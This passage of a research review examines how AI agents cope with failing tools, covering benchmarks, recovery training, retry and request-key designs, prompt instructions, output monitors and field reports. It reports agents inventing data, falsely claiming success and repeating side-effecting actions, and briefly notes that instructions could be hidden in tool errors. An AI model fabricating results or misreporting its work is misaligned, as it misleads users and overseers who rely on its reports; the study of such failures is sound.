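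Even the best combination scored 23 points lower than it did with working tools. At a lower, more realistic failure rate of 5%, training and memory together raised the pass rate from 53.2% to 62.2%, close to the score with no failures.

After every test task, the researchers updated the memory's estimates using the benchmark's record of whether the run had succeeded, which a deployed agent would often lack. In a separate test on all 1,339 shop tasks, the memory raised the pass rate from 23.2% to 41.6% with these updates and to 37.8% without them, so most of the benefit does not depend on knowing the outcomes. Most of the gain came from the rules and the list of alternative tools, which added 10.5 points by themselves, while the initial estimates alone added 1.7.

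Training and the memory seemed to help with different faults. The memory raised the pass rate by 18 to 25 points in runs with timeouts, rate limits, server errors or malformed responses, where the agent can tell from the error message which rule applies. In runs with wrong values, the memory lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points. Adding training raised it by 10.5 points in those runs and by 10 to 13 points in runs with refused credentials or changed data formats. This breakdown is approximate, but it makes sense that the memory's advice about errors does little for an agent that has not noticed one.

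The model's training in the shop carried over only weakly to other settings. Without a memory for the new setting, the trained model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points, or three tasks out of 200, on general function calling. Telephone support showed no reliable change. When the researchers wrote a memory for the new setting, the gains rose to 9.0 and 5.0 points. The model may have learned mainly which of the shop's tools to try next, or it may have learned general habits too weak to show up elsewhere. Because each model was trained only once, even the direction of the smaller gains is uncertain.

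Chen and colleagues also tested standard fine-tuning and standard GRPO without the memory, and both made almost no difference. When tools failed, the fine-tuned model passed 24.0% of the 1,339 tasks and the GRPO model passed 23.0%, compared with 23.2% for the base model.

### How much success-only training explains

The claim that success-only training leaves agents unprepared can mean either that it damages a model's existing ability to recover from failures or that it fails to teach recovery. These experiments give little support to the first interpretation, because agents trained on successes recovered about as often as the models they started from, or more often. The comparison by Hu and colleagues directly supports the second for agents' own errors, and PALADIN provides weaker support for it in simulated tool failures.

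However, these experiments provide limited evidence about damage from training on clean runs, because starting models such as Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Llama-3.1-8B had already been trained by their developers. Outsiders do not know how many failed calls that training contained. If it consisted mostly of clean runs, any damage happened before the experiments began, and further clean runs might add little to it. Only a developer could test this, by varying the share of failures in the original training.

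A lack of examples also cannot fully explain why agents are fragile. In the shop experiment, advice in the prompt improved recovery more than training did, without changing the model. The models must therefore already have been able to respond correctly to many explicit failures, but did not do so without prompting. Success-only training might be the reason, but a system prompt that demands a finished task could have the same effect. In the desktop and terminal experiments, agents still failed to recover from most of their errors after training on thousands of repairs.

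The best estimate of how much training alone helps with broken tools is the 6.3 points that Chen and colleagues measured in the shop, but they had no matched group trained on clean runs. None of the experiments combined broken tools, equal amounts of clean and recovery data, unfamiliar faults and a test without extra advice.

Most recovery training is still success-only training. Hu and colleagues, Xie and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues kept only demonstrations in which the agent eventually finished the task. Chen and colleagues included tasks that could not be completed, but gave no reward for recognising this and stopping. Agents trained this way see many examples of persistence that worked and few or no examples of honestly reporting that the data were unavailable. PALADIN's stored cases do include stopping and reporting. Without the stored cases, its agents in three of four families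 falsely claimed success more often than agents trained on clean runs. If the database in the sales example is down all day, an agent that has learned only from successful repairs has no example of the message it should send the manager.

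## Trials of measures taken while the agent runs

Developers who cannot retrain a model can still make the client handle some failures itself, add instructions to the prompt, reword or move error messages, and check results and answers before anyone relies on them.

### Retries, cut-offs and request keys

Programmers dealt with unreliable services long before language models existed. Three of their standard measures run in the client, so they work the same way whichever model the agent uses.

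With **capped retries with growing delays**, the client repeats a failed call after 1 second, then after 2 more, then after 4 more, and then gives up and passes the error to the model. If the currency converter in the sales report example is down for five seconds and rejects every call at once, three immediate retries would all fail within a fraction of a second. The delayed retries happen 1, 3 and 7 seconds after the first attempt, so the third succeeds. Clients usually add a random amount to each delay so that many agents that failed at the same moment do not all retry at once. The cap limits the time lost on permanent failures. Developers also have to account for retries by the model itself. If the client makes up to four attempts per call and the model repeats the call twice, a service that stays down receives 12 requests.

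**Switching off a failing tool.** After, say, five failures in a row, the client stops sending calls to the tool and returns an error immediately. Programmers call this a circuit breaker. After 30 seconds the client lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the client switches the tool back on. Otherwise it waits again. This helps an agent with a limit of 20 steps, because the agent can learn from the error that the tool is off instead of using up steps to find out. The method cannot catch silent failures, since the client counts them as successes.

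**Request keys.** These stop a retry from making the same payment twice:

1. Before the first attempt, the client creates a unique key for the payment and sends it with the request.
2. The server makes the payment and stores the key with the result.
3. The confirmation gets lost, and the client sees a timeout.
4. The client repeats the request with the same key.
5. The server finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

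When an agent's model itself retries a payment, it writes a new tool call. A client that creates one key per call will give the retry a new key, so the server will pay twice. The key has to identify the intended payment, for example by combining the task number with the invoice number. If the client builds it only from the recipient and the amount, the server will wrongly block a second payment that the user wants.

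There is little evidence on how well these measures work with agents. Woo and colleagues list several agent frameworks that handle failed calls, including a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit that retries a failed tool up to three times. In an October 2026 survey, they found no controlled evaluation of such handlers. They also tested a client with automatic retries. On Kraishan's 24 tasks, it did no better than their other measures, which had no measurable effect.

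They cite a 2026 paper by Jiapeng Li, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, for the finding that blind retries of tools with side effects duplicate the action. In the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 also often added a record again after a false error. Neither result measures how many duplicates request keys would prevent in practice. But where a server supports keys and the client assigns them correctly, the protection does not depend on the model's judgement, which is a strong reason to prefer keys to an instruction such as "do not pay twice".

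### Four instructions in the prompt

The easiest measure is to add a sentence to the prompt, and four groups have tested this. Their results range from having no effect to almost eliminating the problem.

| Instruction | Models | Result without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Tools may fail; check results, look for other routes, stop if there are none | Nine, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 21.9% → 42.0% of tasks with faults |
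| Check after each call whether the result is as expected | Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without thinking | Noticed 60.6% → 59.6% of silent failures |
| Report missing data and never invent a value | Four, including Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fabricated in 17.3% → 13.7% of runs |
| Write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Dishonest in 14.1% → 0.9% of answers |

The first is Zhu and colleagues' failure-aware prompt for ToolMaze, which opens with the warning that "tools may occasionally fail or return unexpected data". They tell the agent to consider whether a result has the fields, types and sensible values that the next step needs. They also tell it that different combinations of tools may achieve the same thing, and that it should stop and report which step failed if it has no route left. A sample report mentions data that were still corrupted "after retry", which hints at retrying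 too.

With the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate rose for all four kinds of fault. Besides the gain with brief outages described earlier, it rose from 27% to 39.5% with explicit permanent faults and from about 6% to between 25% and 28% with silent ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gained even more on silent transient faults, rising from 7% to 43%. On the same faults, MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose only from 6% to 7.5%. The prompt seems to have helped with wrong data only when the model could recognise it.

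The prompt changes several things at once, so the experiment cannot show which part helped. Some of the gain on permanent faults probably comes from the permission to stop, since stopping counts as success on the simplest tasks. It is also unclear whether the warning makes agents distrust good data. The paper lists similar scores for both prompts when tools work. But it describes using the warning only in runs with faults, so the scores listed for the warning prompt may come from repeat runs with the standard prompt.

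The second instruction had no measurable effect. Kraishan told the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, "after every tool call, briefly check whether the result is what you expected". Across all faults, the rate of noticing rose by 0.6 points in one version and 2.5 in the other, which could easily be chance. False alarms, recovery and repeated calls did not change.

Kraishan contrasts this with Sun and colleagues' experiments, where a short disclaimer helped models detect wrong results. Those models only had to judge one result, whereas his agents had to notice the problem during a longer task. The wording of the instruction may also matter, because an agent that looks up a share price has no particular price to expect and so has nothing to compare the result with. Kraishan's basic prompt also had the agents keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, and the added instruction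 gave them no alternative.

The fourth instruction, from Sethi and colleagues, requires the model to begin its answer with the line "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The model must choose FAILED if the tool returned no usable value, and the instruction lists examples, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. With this instruction, 6 of 688 answers were dishonest. The result improved on 92 questions and got worse on one.

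Sethi and colleagues compared this with two instructions that asked the model to verify the result but named no failure state. One replaced the sentence telling the model to rely on the tool's value and lowered the dishonest rate to 4.5%. The other kept that sentence and lowered the rate to 6.5%. They conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. This is plausible, because a model that must write OK or FAILED has to make a decision it could otherwise skip.

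But the successful instruction also lists what a failure looks like, and the list covers most of the eight kinds of failure in the test. The researchers chose the instruction using half of the subject areas and confirmed it on the other half, but both halves contained the same kinds of failure, so the list may explain part of the instruction's advantage. The instruction still helped when they added it to the prompts of three agent frameworks. Dishonesty fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI on the confirmation half, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents.

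A program can also read the status line and stop an answer marked FAILED from reaching the next step. Over 99% of the answers with that mark were honest reports. When the model left the line out, it fabricated nearly half the time, so a missing line is also a warning. The experiment cannot show how often the model would write FAILED when the result was usable, because every result in the test was unusable, and a model that always wrote FAILED and declined to answer would have had a perfect score.

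Kaynar and colleagues tested the remaining instruction, which briefly told agents to report unavailable data and never give a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell most when the agent received an explicit error. For instance, it fell from 15% to 6% when permission was denied. When the tool returned partial results, fabrication went from 38% to 40%. An agent that adds up two of the four sales rows has obtained both values from a tool, so it can follow the instruction and still email the wrong total.

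That case probably explains much of the difference between the four results. Instructions about honesty work when the agent can see that it has no answer. When the data is plausible but wrong, the agent also needs a way to recognise the error, and a general request to check does not provide one. Nobody has tested the OK-or-FAILED line on a truncated table, where each remaining row is usable and the model would have little reason to write FAILED.

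### The same error in a different place

In Woo and colleagues' first study, five of the six models rarely retried after a temporary error until the researchers moved the error text from the tool result into the user's message. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, already retried in 98% of cases.

The researchers also wrote one sentence of guidance for each kind of error. For a temporary failure, it was "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." The guidance for an error in the arguments was an instruction to correct the value named in the message, and for a refusal it was an instruction to inform the user. Adding the guidance to the tool result improved the next action in five of the six models. When both versions contained the guidance, four models still did better with the error in the user's message.

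The best version in this study deleted the failed call from the history, but Llama-3.1-8B then kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Even with the added order "Do not call any tool again", it stopped in none of 60 cases. When the researchers put the note in a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60.

Their second study therefore kept the failed call in the history and put the note after it. The two studies together covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of permanent errors when the researchers left the conversation unchanged, 2% when they deleted the failed call, and 100% when they kept the call and added the note. Without the two Llama models that had this problem, keeping and deleting the call gave almost the same average. Developers who want one format for many models have good reason to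 keep the history, but it will make little difference for most models.

These scenarios were artificial, so the researchers also inserted errors at 30 places in six recorded sessions of a coding agent. When the note followed the failed call, the two models took the right next step in 56% and 58% of cases, about 34 percentage points more than with the original conversation. The 30 places came from only 19 of the agent's messages, so a different set of sessions could give quite different figures.

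The third study used the same format in complete tasks, but this time the software had to find and classify the errors itself, using the fixed wording rules described earlier. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, the software raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from brief outages, where Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 3% to 43%. The gains are large given that the software gave the right guidance on fewer than a third of the errors.

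A client that knew the exact kind of every fault did better still, by 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones. It put its guidance in the tool result, which the first two studies had found to be the weaker place. Knowing what went wrong seems able to outweigh a poor position, although the two systems also differed in other ways. Tool builders usually know more about a failure than any program that reads the message later, so the easiest improvement may be to have the tool report whether a retry can help.

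On Kraishan's tasks, the software made no measurable difference (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger). Woo and colleagues suggest that one better decision may not change the final state of a long task. The software also had little room to improve recovery, since only the missing tool had clearly lowered it in Kraishan's experiment. The software classes that error as ambiguous and so gives no guidance for it.

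A small test with a coding agent better shows how the note can help a user. Two Qwen3 models each had six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs after a single request. Without it, the smaller model reported the problem in four of six runs and the larger in three of six, after averages of 7.7 and 3.8 requests. In the other five runs, the agent never received the data and wrote a results file with invented contents. Results for temporary errors were mixed. The larger model passed all six tasks with the note and three without, but the smaller one passed two with it and three without.

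The method also carries two risks that Woo and colleagues did not measure. Their software cannot distinguish a database query from a payment, so it may output a promise that a retry will succeed even when the first attempt has already taken effect. It also copies the tool's error text into a user message. Models tend to give user messages more authority than tool results, so an attacker who controls a tool could hide instructions in an error.

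### Notes that name the broken rule and the other tools

All of these measures depend on an error message or on the model detecting a problem by itself. *Outcome Monitors* describes a program that looks for silent failures by comparing each result with rules about what that tool normally returns. If a result breaks a rule, the program leaves it unchanged but attaches a note that names the rule and lists tools the agent could use instead. The agent can ignore the note.

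For ToolMaze, the program learned its rules from runs in which every tool worked. It accepted only rules that every example satisfied, and most rules also required a minimum number of examples. The table lists the main kinds of rule, with invented violations from the sales report.

| Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| A field that was present in every clean result must be present | A sales row has no amount |
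| A value that repeats part of the request must match it | The agent asks for September and gets August |
| A number that was always positive must be positive | An amount of −12,000 euros |
| A category must be one of the known values | The order status is "blue" |
| Two numbers must keep their fixed relation | The price with 20% tax is not 1.2 times the net price |
| Dates must be in the right order | A delivery happened before the order |

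The main test used 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, each with a silent fault, and four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Every agent's prompt already warned of faults and instructed it to inspect unexpected results. Together the agents completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the notes and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with them. In 62 cases only the run with notes succeeded, and in 7 only the run without them did. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 5 of 80 tasks without the notes and 20 with them. The two DeepSeek models still benefited from the notes when allowed to think at length first.

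The researchers then tested parts of the note separately to see what helped. Agents given a warning without the list of other tools did no better than agents given no note. Adding the list back raised completion by 11.4 points. Naming the exact rule instead of giving a general warning made no detectable difference, although the test could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. After a note, agents switched to one of the listed tools in 49% of cases and retried in 14%.

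This suggests that, once warned, the agents struggled mainly to find another route. The list of rules and alternative tools in Chen and colleagues' agent memory had a similar effect. But in ToolMaze, the program could take the alternatives from the benchmark's own files, which list the tools that can replace one another. In a company, someone would have to compile and maintain that list.

The rules are easier to obtain. The researchers used three sources:

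- **Recorded runs.** For ToolMaze, 400 clean runs yielded about 15,000 rules in under two seconds.
- **Published formats.** For AppWorld, the program used the official description of each tool's results, which covers missing fields and wrong types.
- **Existing records.** For a simulated shop, it learned from the order database which statuses exist and how payments relate to prices.

Each source has weaknesses in practice. Recorded runs are useful only if their results were correct, and a fault that was always present will look normal. A legitimate change, such as a new order status or the first refund, will violate a learned rule. None of these kinds of rule would catch the two missing rows in the sales report, because each remaining row is correct.

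Detection also depended on how closely the faults matched the rules. On ToolMaze's harder tasks, the program flagged 79.6% of the silent faults. The researchers then added faults based on real production incidents and written without knowledge of the rules. The program flagged only about 46% of these and did not raise task completion. It found 25 of 30 errors in structured values, such as a wrong type or a negative price, but only 6 of 27 errors in ordinary text.

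Notes helped most when a fault would otherwise stop the agent from finishing. In the simulated shop, notes about impossible order statuses raised one DeepSeek model's success from 6 to 20 tasks out of 50. The model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without notes about payments that did not add up, because it could usually finish anyway. In a test on AppWorld, agents completed 25 of 32 tasks both with and without notes.

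False alarms matter more when faults are rare. The program flagged 1.39% of correct results in ToolMaze. Suppose an agent's tools return 100,000 results and 0.5% of them are silently wrong, the share assumed in the earlier calculations. The program would flag about 398 of the 500 wrong results and 1,383 of the 99,500 correct ones, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

A false note can mislead an agent even though it doesn't block anything. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, agents completed 74 tasks both with and without the program. Five runs succeeded only with it and five only without it. The average effect was zero, but the uncertainty of about 5 points either way is large compared with the possible benefit. If 1% of tasks contained a silent fault, a gain of 17 points on those tasks would raise overall success by 0.17 points. An operator would need a much larger test on normal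 traffic to know whether the notes help overall.

In another comparison, on 80 tasks, the notes raised the success rate by 15 percentage points and added only 7% to the cost of running the agents. The researchers also tried a version of an existing method in which a second model reviews each tool call before the agent makes it. That reviewer raised the success rate by 3.75 points, which could be chance, and multiplied the cost by six. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewer, because it checks each call before the tool has returned a result that could be wrong.

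### Checking the answer before the user sees it

Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that follows the whole run and checks the final answer. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews the run after every step and can send the agent advice up to five times. Its instructions describe common mistakes, such as repeating a call that can never work, and the right response to each kind of fault.

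When the agent submits an answer, the monitor checks it in this order:

1. Code looks for the main values in the answer. If it finds none that it can check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
2. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ.
3. For other answers, code searches the tool results for the stated values and rejects the answer if none of them appears.
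4. If the answer passes, the model checks whether it addresses the question that the user asked.

The recalculation has to come before the search. If an agent adds up four rows without using the calculator, the correct total of 40,000 euros will not appear in any tool result, and a search alone would reject it. The search requires only one matching value, so an answer with one real and one invented figure can pass. If an answer is rejected, the agent receives an explanation and may revise the answer once.

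| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| "Code-only" version | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |

The "code-only" version leaves out the fourth check. The paper does not say that this version also switches off the advice during the run, so the name may apply only to the check of the final answer. If so, its 54.7% does not show what code can achieve without a second model. No other version in the paper separates the advice from the answer checks. Much of the gain in correct answers may come from the advice. The two Llama models, the weakest agents, gained about 20 points each from having a much stronger model review their work, while DeepSeek-V4 gained 6 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

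The monitor's supervision adds an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps, and checking the answer can add another. The supervising model is stronger than the agent's, so an operator might do better to have it perform the task itself, but the researchers did not test this.

An earlier version asked the model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. Kaynar and colleagues explain that the model had to judge whether answers were correct without a way to verify them. The later design checks the numbers with code and tells the model not to judge them.

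The code also rejected some correct results because it misread tasks whose answer was a converted total. In the sales report, for example, it could compare the correct answer of 44,000 dollars with the sum of 40,000 euros and find a mismatch.

Partial results remained the hardest fault. The full monitor lowered fabrication there only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with the code-only version the rate was 40.7%. Truncated data come without an error, so the supervising model took no action in 224 of the 324 runs. The answer check could not help much either, because it recalculates totals from the same incomplete rows. If the database returns 12,000 and 8,500 euros, the code will confirm that they add up to 20,500. To catch the mistake, it would need information from outside those rows, such as a separate count of September's sales.

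## Observations of deployed agents

Vuddanti and colleagues, who built PALADIN, assert that tool failures dominate real use. To check this, researchers would need logs from deployed agents showing how many valid calls fail and how many tasks go wrong as a result. No lab or large operator seems to have published a good figure for either.

The available evidence is indirect and consists mostly of shares of failures, which cannot be converted to rates without knowing how often the agent fails overall. For example, if broken tools cause 26% of an agent's failed tasks, they spoil about one task in 385 when the agent fails 1% of its tasks, but about one in ten when it fails 40%.

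### Unplanned failures on live servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with 36 real tool servers, including ones for web search, Slack and financial data. The study injected no faults, but the live servers could return rate limits, version mismatches and temporary errors. A run passed if the answer covered at least 75% of the facts the task required. Pass rates ranged from 40.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82.2% for Muse Spark.

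An automatic diagnosis then gave each of the roughly 6,900 failures one main cause.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Combined the results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Called no tool | 10.5% |
| Failed to recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Misread a result | 7.6% |
| Wrote invalid arguments | 6.9% |
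| Invented facts, made logical errors or broke constraints | 9.9% |

Failed error recovery is the category closest to tool failure. Its 10.3% share comes to about 710 of the 20,000 runs, or 3.6%. By the same calculation, it spoiled about 2% of Muse Spark's runs and 8% of runs by GLM-4.7, an open model.

The true share of tasks lost to broken tools could be lower, because some of the errors probably came from the agents' own bad requests. It could also be higher, because the diagnosis might have recorded a tool failure as an agent's mistake, such as stopping too early when the agent gave up after a timeout, or misreading a result when the server returned a wrong value. The main results also do not show how often the servers failed, so they give no recovery rate.

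Conditions were probably better than in ordinary use because experts had already completed each task with the same tools, and the researchers fixed the server versions and restarted the servers between evaluations. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) started with 5,588 server configurations and kept 70 servers, leaving out any that required an access key. This makes the benchmark easier to reproduce, but agents tested on it will never encounter an expired key.

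### Bug reports on GitHub

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) identifies 1,196 separate failures of agent software in 229 projects. It draws them from 467 bug reports and proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs.

The most common type of failure, at 26.3%, was a valid request to an outside tool that had changed or was unavailable. In another 14.9%, the agent misused a tool, for example by inventing an argument. The researchers attributed 51.7% of the failures to the agent, 47.5% to outside conditions and the rest to both. A second person independently labelled 150 of the failures, and agreement on the type of failure had a kappa of 0.65, so the shares are approximate.

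Tool failures were the largest single type, making up about a quarter of the failures. In a comparison set of 397 failures described in research papers, only 2.8% were failures of outside tools. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that researchers neglect a problem practitioners face every day, because different kinds of failure are visible in the two sources and neither is a random sample of deployed agents.

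The GitHub sample probably favours explicit failures. The search terms included "error", "timeout" and "crash", which are more likely to appear in a report when the software has displayed a message that the developer can copy. A user who receives last week's exchange rate may never notice the failure. The number of bug reports also reflects how many different problems developers found, not how often each occurred. A changed interface that breaks an agent for 10,000 users may lead to one report, and a timeout that clears on the second attempt probably leads to none.

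In a sample of 50 reported failures that occurred while agents were carrying out actions, 17 had a visible fix. Ten of those 17 had a cause outside the agent, and in all ten, developers removed the fault there instead of making the agent better at recovering from it. Ten cases are too few to show how developers generally respond.

### The 38% figure from IBM

*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from production deployments of CUGA, IBM's general-purpose agent, where parsing problems account for nearly 38% of observed task failures. The paper does not say how many failures or deployments were counted, or over what period, and nobody outside IBM can check the figure. The paper's own data come from benchmarks, including 1,940 model calls on 24 AppWorld tasks.

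The figure also does not measure tool failures. A parsing problem occurs when software cannot read what the model has written, for example because a bracket or a required field is missing. In the sales report example, if the agent left a bracket out of its request to the currency converter, the client could not read the request, so a working converter would never run.

Mulian and colleagues call parsing problems the largest single source of breakdowns. To handle them, they made the client try several ways of reading the model's output, from a strict check to repairing the broken text, none of which requires more reliable tools. If they are right, this counts against the claim that tool failures are the main cause of breakdowns, at least for this agent.

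### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

Unlike the sources above, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows failures from their cause to the user, in a personal assistant that Wu built and uses. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, which collect notes, write digests and send them to Wu through chat apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automatic checks reported no problem. The table shows how Wu grouped them.

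| Type of silent failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the computer system | 1 | An older command shell disabled a monitoring script's alarm |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for five days |
| Error lost, or passed on without its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached Wu as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Failure turned into a plausible false report | 4 | An error message became news of a "platform crisis" |
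| Missed operating step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

The false news report began with one bad character:

1. A nightly job was sending about 290 notes to a language model, which was to pick out interesting signals. One note contained a character that the software could not write correctly.
2. The program crashed while writing the request and sent only part of it.
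3. The software that passes requests to the model rejected the incomplete request with the error "HTTP 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function printed the error to the channel that carried the results, so the job saved the error text as if it were a signal from the notes.
5. In the next stage, a model received these error messages with an instruction to find connections between signals. It wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
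6. The assistant sent the analysis to Wu as part of a routine digest.

The most important fix was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel. The failure was explicit at step 3 but became silent at step 4, when ordinary software put the error text where data belonged. This resembles Sethi and colleagues' finding that models fabricated most when unusable text appeared in place of an answer. But the model in Wu's system did not choose its own tool calls at this point, so the incident does not show whether an agent would have retried.

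An error message can lose the information needed to deal with the error as it passes between programs. Wu's evening digest failed two days in a row because the client had stopped using its main model provider after repeated failures, and other jobs had used up the backup's free quota earlier in the day. The backup's reply included the exhausted quota as the reason, but the message passed through three programs, and each left out part of it. An agent that read only "Bad Gateway" might reasonably retry, although no retry could succeed until the quota renewed.

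About 70% of the silent failures were discovered when a person noticed something odd in the assistant's output. The assistant's 4,286 automatic tests found almost none, partly because Wu collected only failures that the tests had missed. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone noticed or understood them. In the longest case, the operating system was blocking backups to an external disk. It was also blocking the programs that Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that looked normal.

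Wu also checked 15 of the incidents against the assistant's automatic rules. The rules in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them, but the rules added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. Rules written after a failure can apparently prevent a repeat, but they give little protection against new kinds of failure.

These records cannot show how common silent failures are. Wu left out failures that raised an alarm, and could not include any that nobody had noticed yet. Several incidents, such as the job missing from the schedule, did not involve a broken tool. Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, which also helped run the system and drafted the paper. No independent person checked the labels. Wu also knew the assistant well and set aside time each week to inspect its output, so an ordinary customer would probably have noticed less.

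### When the platform restarts the agent

An agent's own software can also stop during a task. Developers often ship agents in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The platform that runs a container may stop, restart or replace it at any time, for instance to install an update.

Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, studied 433 public agent systems that run in containers and use LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. 265 of them need to keep conversations, paused runs or memories from one request to the next. Judging from the code and settings, they concluded that 99 of the 265 (37.4%) would lose this information in a restart, and 110 (41.5%) would lose it when the platform replaced the container.

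Another group of systems pauses until a person approves the next action. Of the 56 that the researchers could judge, 23 would lose the paused run if they restarted. If the agent in the sales example asks the manager to approve its email and the container restarts overnight, the manager may find nothing to approve in the morning.

To check their predictions, Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 systems and stopped, restarted or replaced their containers. Fourteen of the 16 predicted failures occurred. In the other two cases, the software had safeguards that did not appear in the public files. All seven predicted successes that the researchers could score also occurred.

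Saving an agent's progress does not remove all the risk, because LangGraph may repeat the step that was under way when the container stopped. If the mail tool has sent the sales figure but the agent has not yet saved that step, the agent may send the email again when it resumes. In a related test on one system, the researchers killed the agent after an external action and resubmitted the request, and the agent repeated the action.

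They also collected 122 repairs that developers had made for problems of this kind. Five used request keys or a similar guard to prevent duplicate actions. Of 23 repairs for interrupted runs, eight only reported the interruption, without resuming the run. This may be the safer choice when a payment may already have gone through, since resuming could repeat it.

These can leave an agent unsure whether its last action took effect, just as a timeout from the mail tool can, but they are not tool failures because the tools may be working perfectly. The percentages are shares of systems, not of runs, and the study did not observe how often platforms restart those systems. It also counts a small public project as much as one with thousands of users, and it leaves out private company systems.

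### Short runs with people watching

Operators can limit the damage from tool failures without knowing how often they happen. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the interviews and on 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so some percentages are based on far fewer answers.

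Of the 60 respondents who reported how long their agents work alone, 68% said that a person intervenes after at most ten steps, and 47% said after fewer than five. At the 2% failure rate used in the earlier calculations, about 10% of five-call runs would include at least one failure, compared with 64% of 50-call runs. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of work in advance, which gives the agent less freedom to try another approach but makes its behaviour easier to predict.

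Many teams restrict what an agent can change. One team's agent investigates software outages but can only read data, and engineers decide what to do with its reports. Other teams test an agent's changes in an isolated environment first, or give it only the permissions its user has. Read-only access prevents errors such as paying an invoice twice after a lost confirmation, though the agent can still report a wrong figure.

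Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to verify results. Human checking helps less with plausible errors, such as the sales total of $22,550.

In the interviews, Pan and colleagues found three recurring reliability problems: too few tests, more mistakes on complex tasks, and difficulty connecting agents to older company systems. Broken tools were not a separate category, although the last problem may include some. This is weak evidence against the claim that tool failures are the main problem. Ordinary retries may already handle most outages without teams thinking much about them.

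The sample also includes only teams that deployed an agent, so it would exclude a team that gave up because its tools kept failing. Many of the teams came from the researchers' own professional networks. Operators may have begun to let newer models work alone for longer since the study ended in November 2025.

### How the observed faults compare with the injected ones

These observations cannot provide the exact proportions of each fault that experiments require. The table compares the faults in Bench2Robust, a test by Chen and colleagues in which 40% of calls fail, with the evidence from deployed agents.

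| Fault | Share of failing calls in Bench2Robust | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, rate limits and server errors | 40% | Part of the 26.3% that Li and colleagues report for outside tools, with no separate figures |
| Refused credentials and changed data formats | 15% | No separate figures |
| Malformed responses | 10% | No separate figures |
| Missing, wrong or outdated data | 35% | No usable count, since many cases go unnoticed |
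| Error text saved as data | Not included | One of the 22 incidents that Wu describes |
| Restart or replacement of the agent | Not included | 37 to 42% of the systems that need saved information would lose it, according to Mastouri and colleagues |

The experiments cover the kinds of outside failure that developers report, but nobody knows whether 35% is too high or too low for silent failures. It is equally hard to judge ToolMaze's choice to make half of its fault conditions silent. Even Chen and colleagues' mildest setting, in which 5% of calls fail, is not based on a measured failure rate.

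Real faults also differ from benchmark faults in where they start. Benchmarks usually place the fault at the tool, and the agent reads the error or false data directly. In Wu's assistant, some of the worst problems arose in the software between the model and the tools, which discarded the cause of an error or presented the error as data. A test of the model alone would miss these problems, but a developer could check for them by making a real service return an error and looking at the text that reaches the model.

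Failures in use may also be more correlated than the random faults in experiments. Wu's evening digest failed two days in a row because other jobs had already used up a shared quota. Chen and colleagues' random faults, by contrast, never hit the same tool more than twice in a row. None of these sources measures how long tool outages usually last, so they cannot show how often a retry would have been enough.
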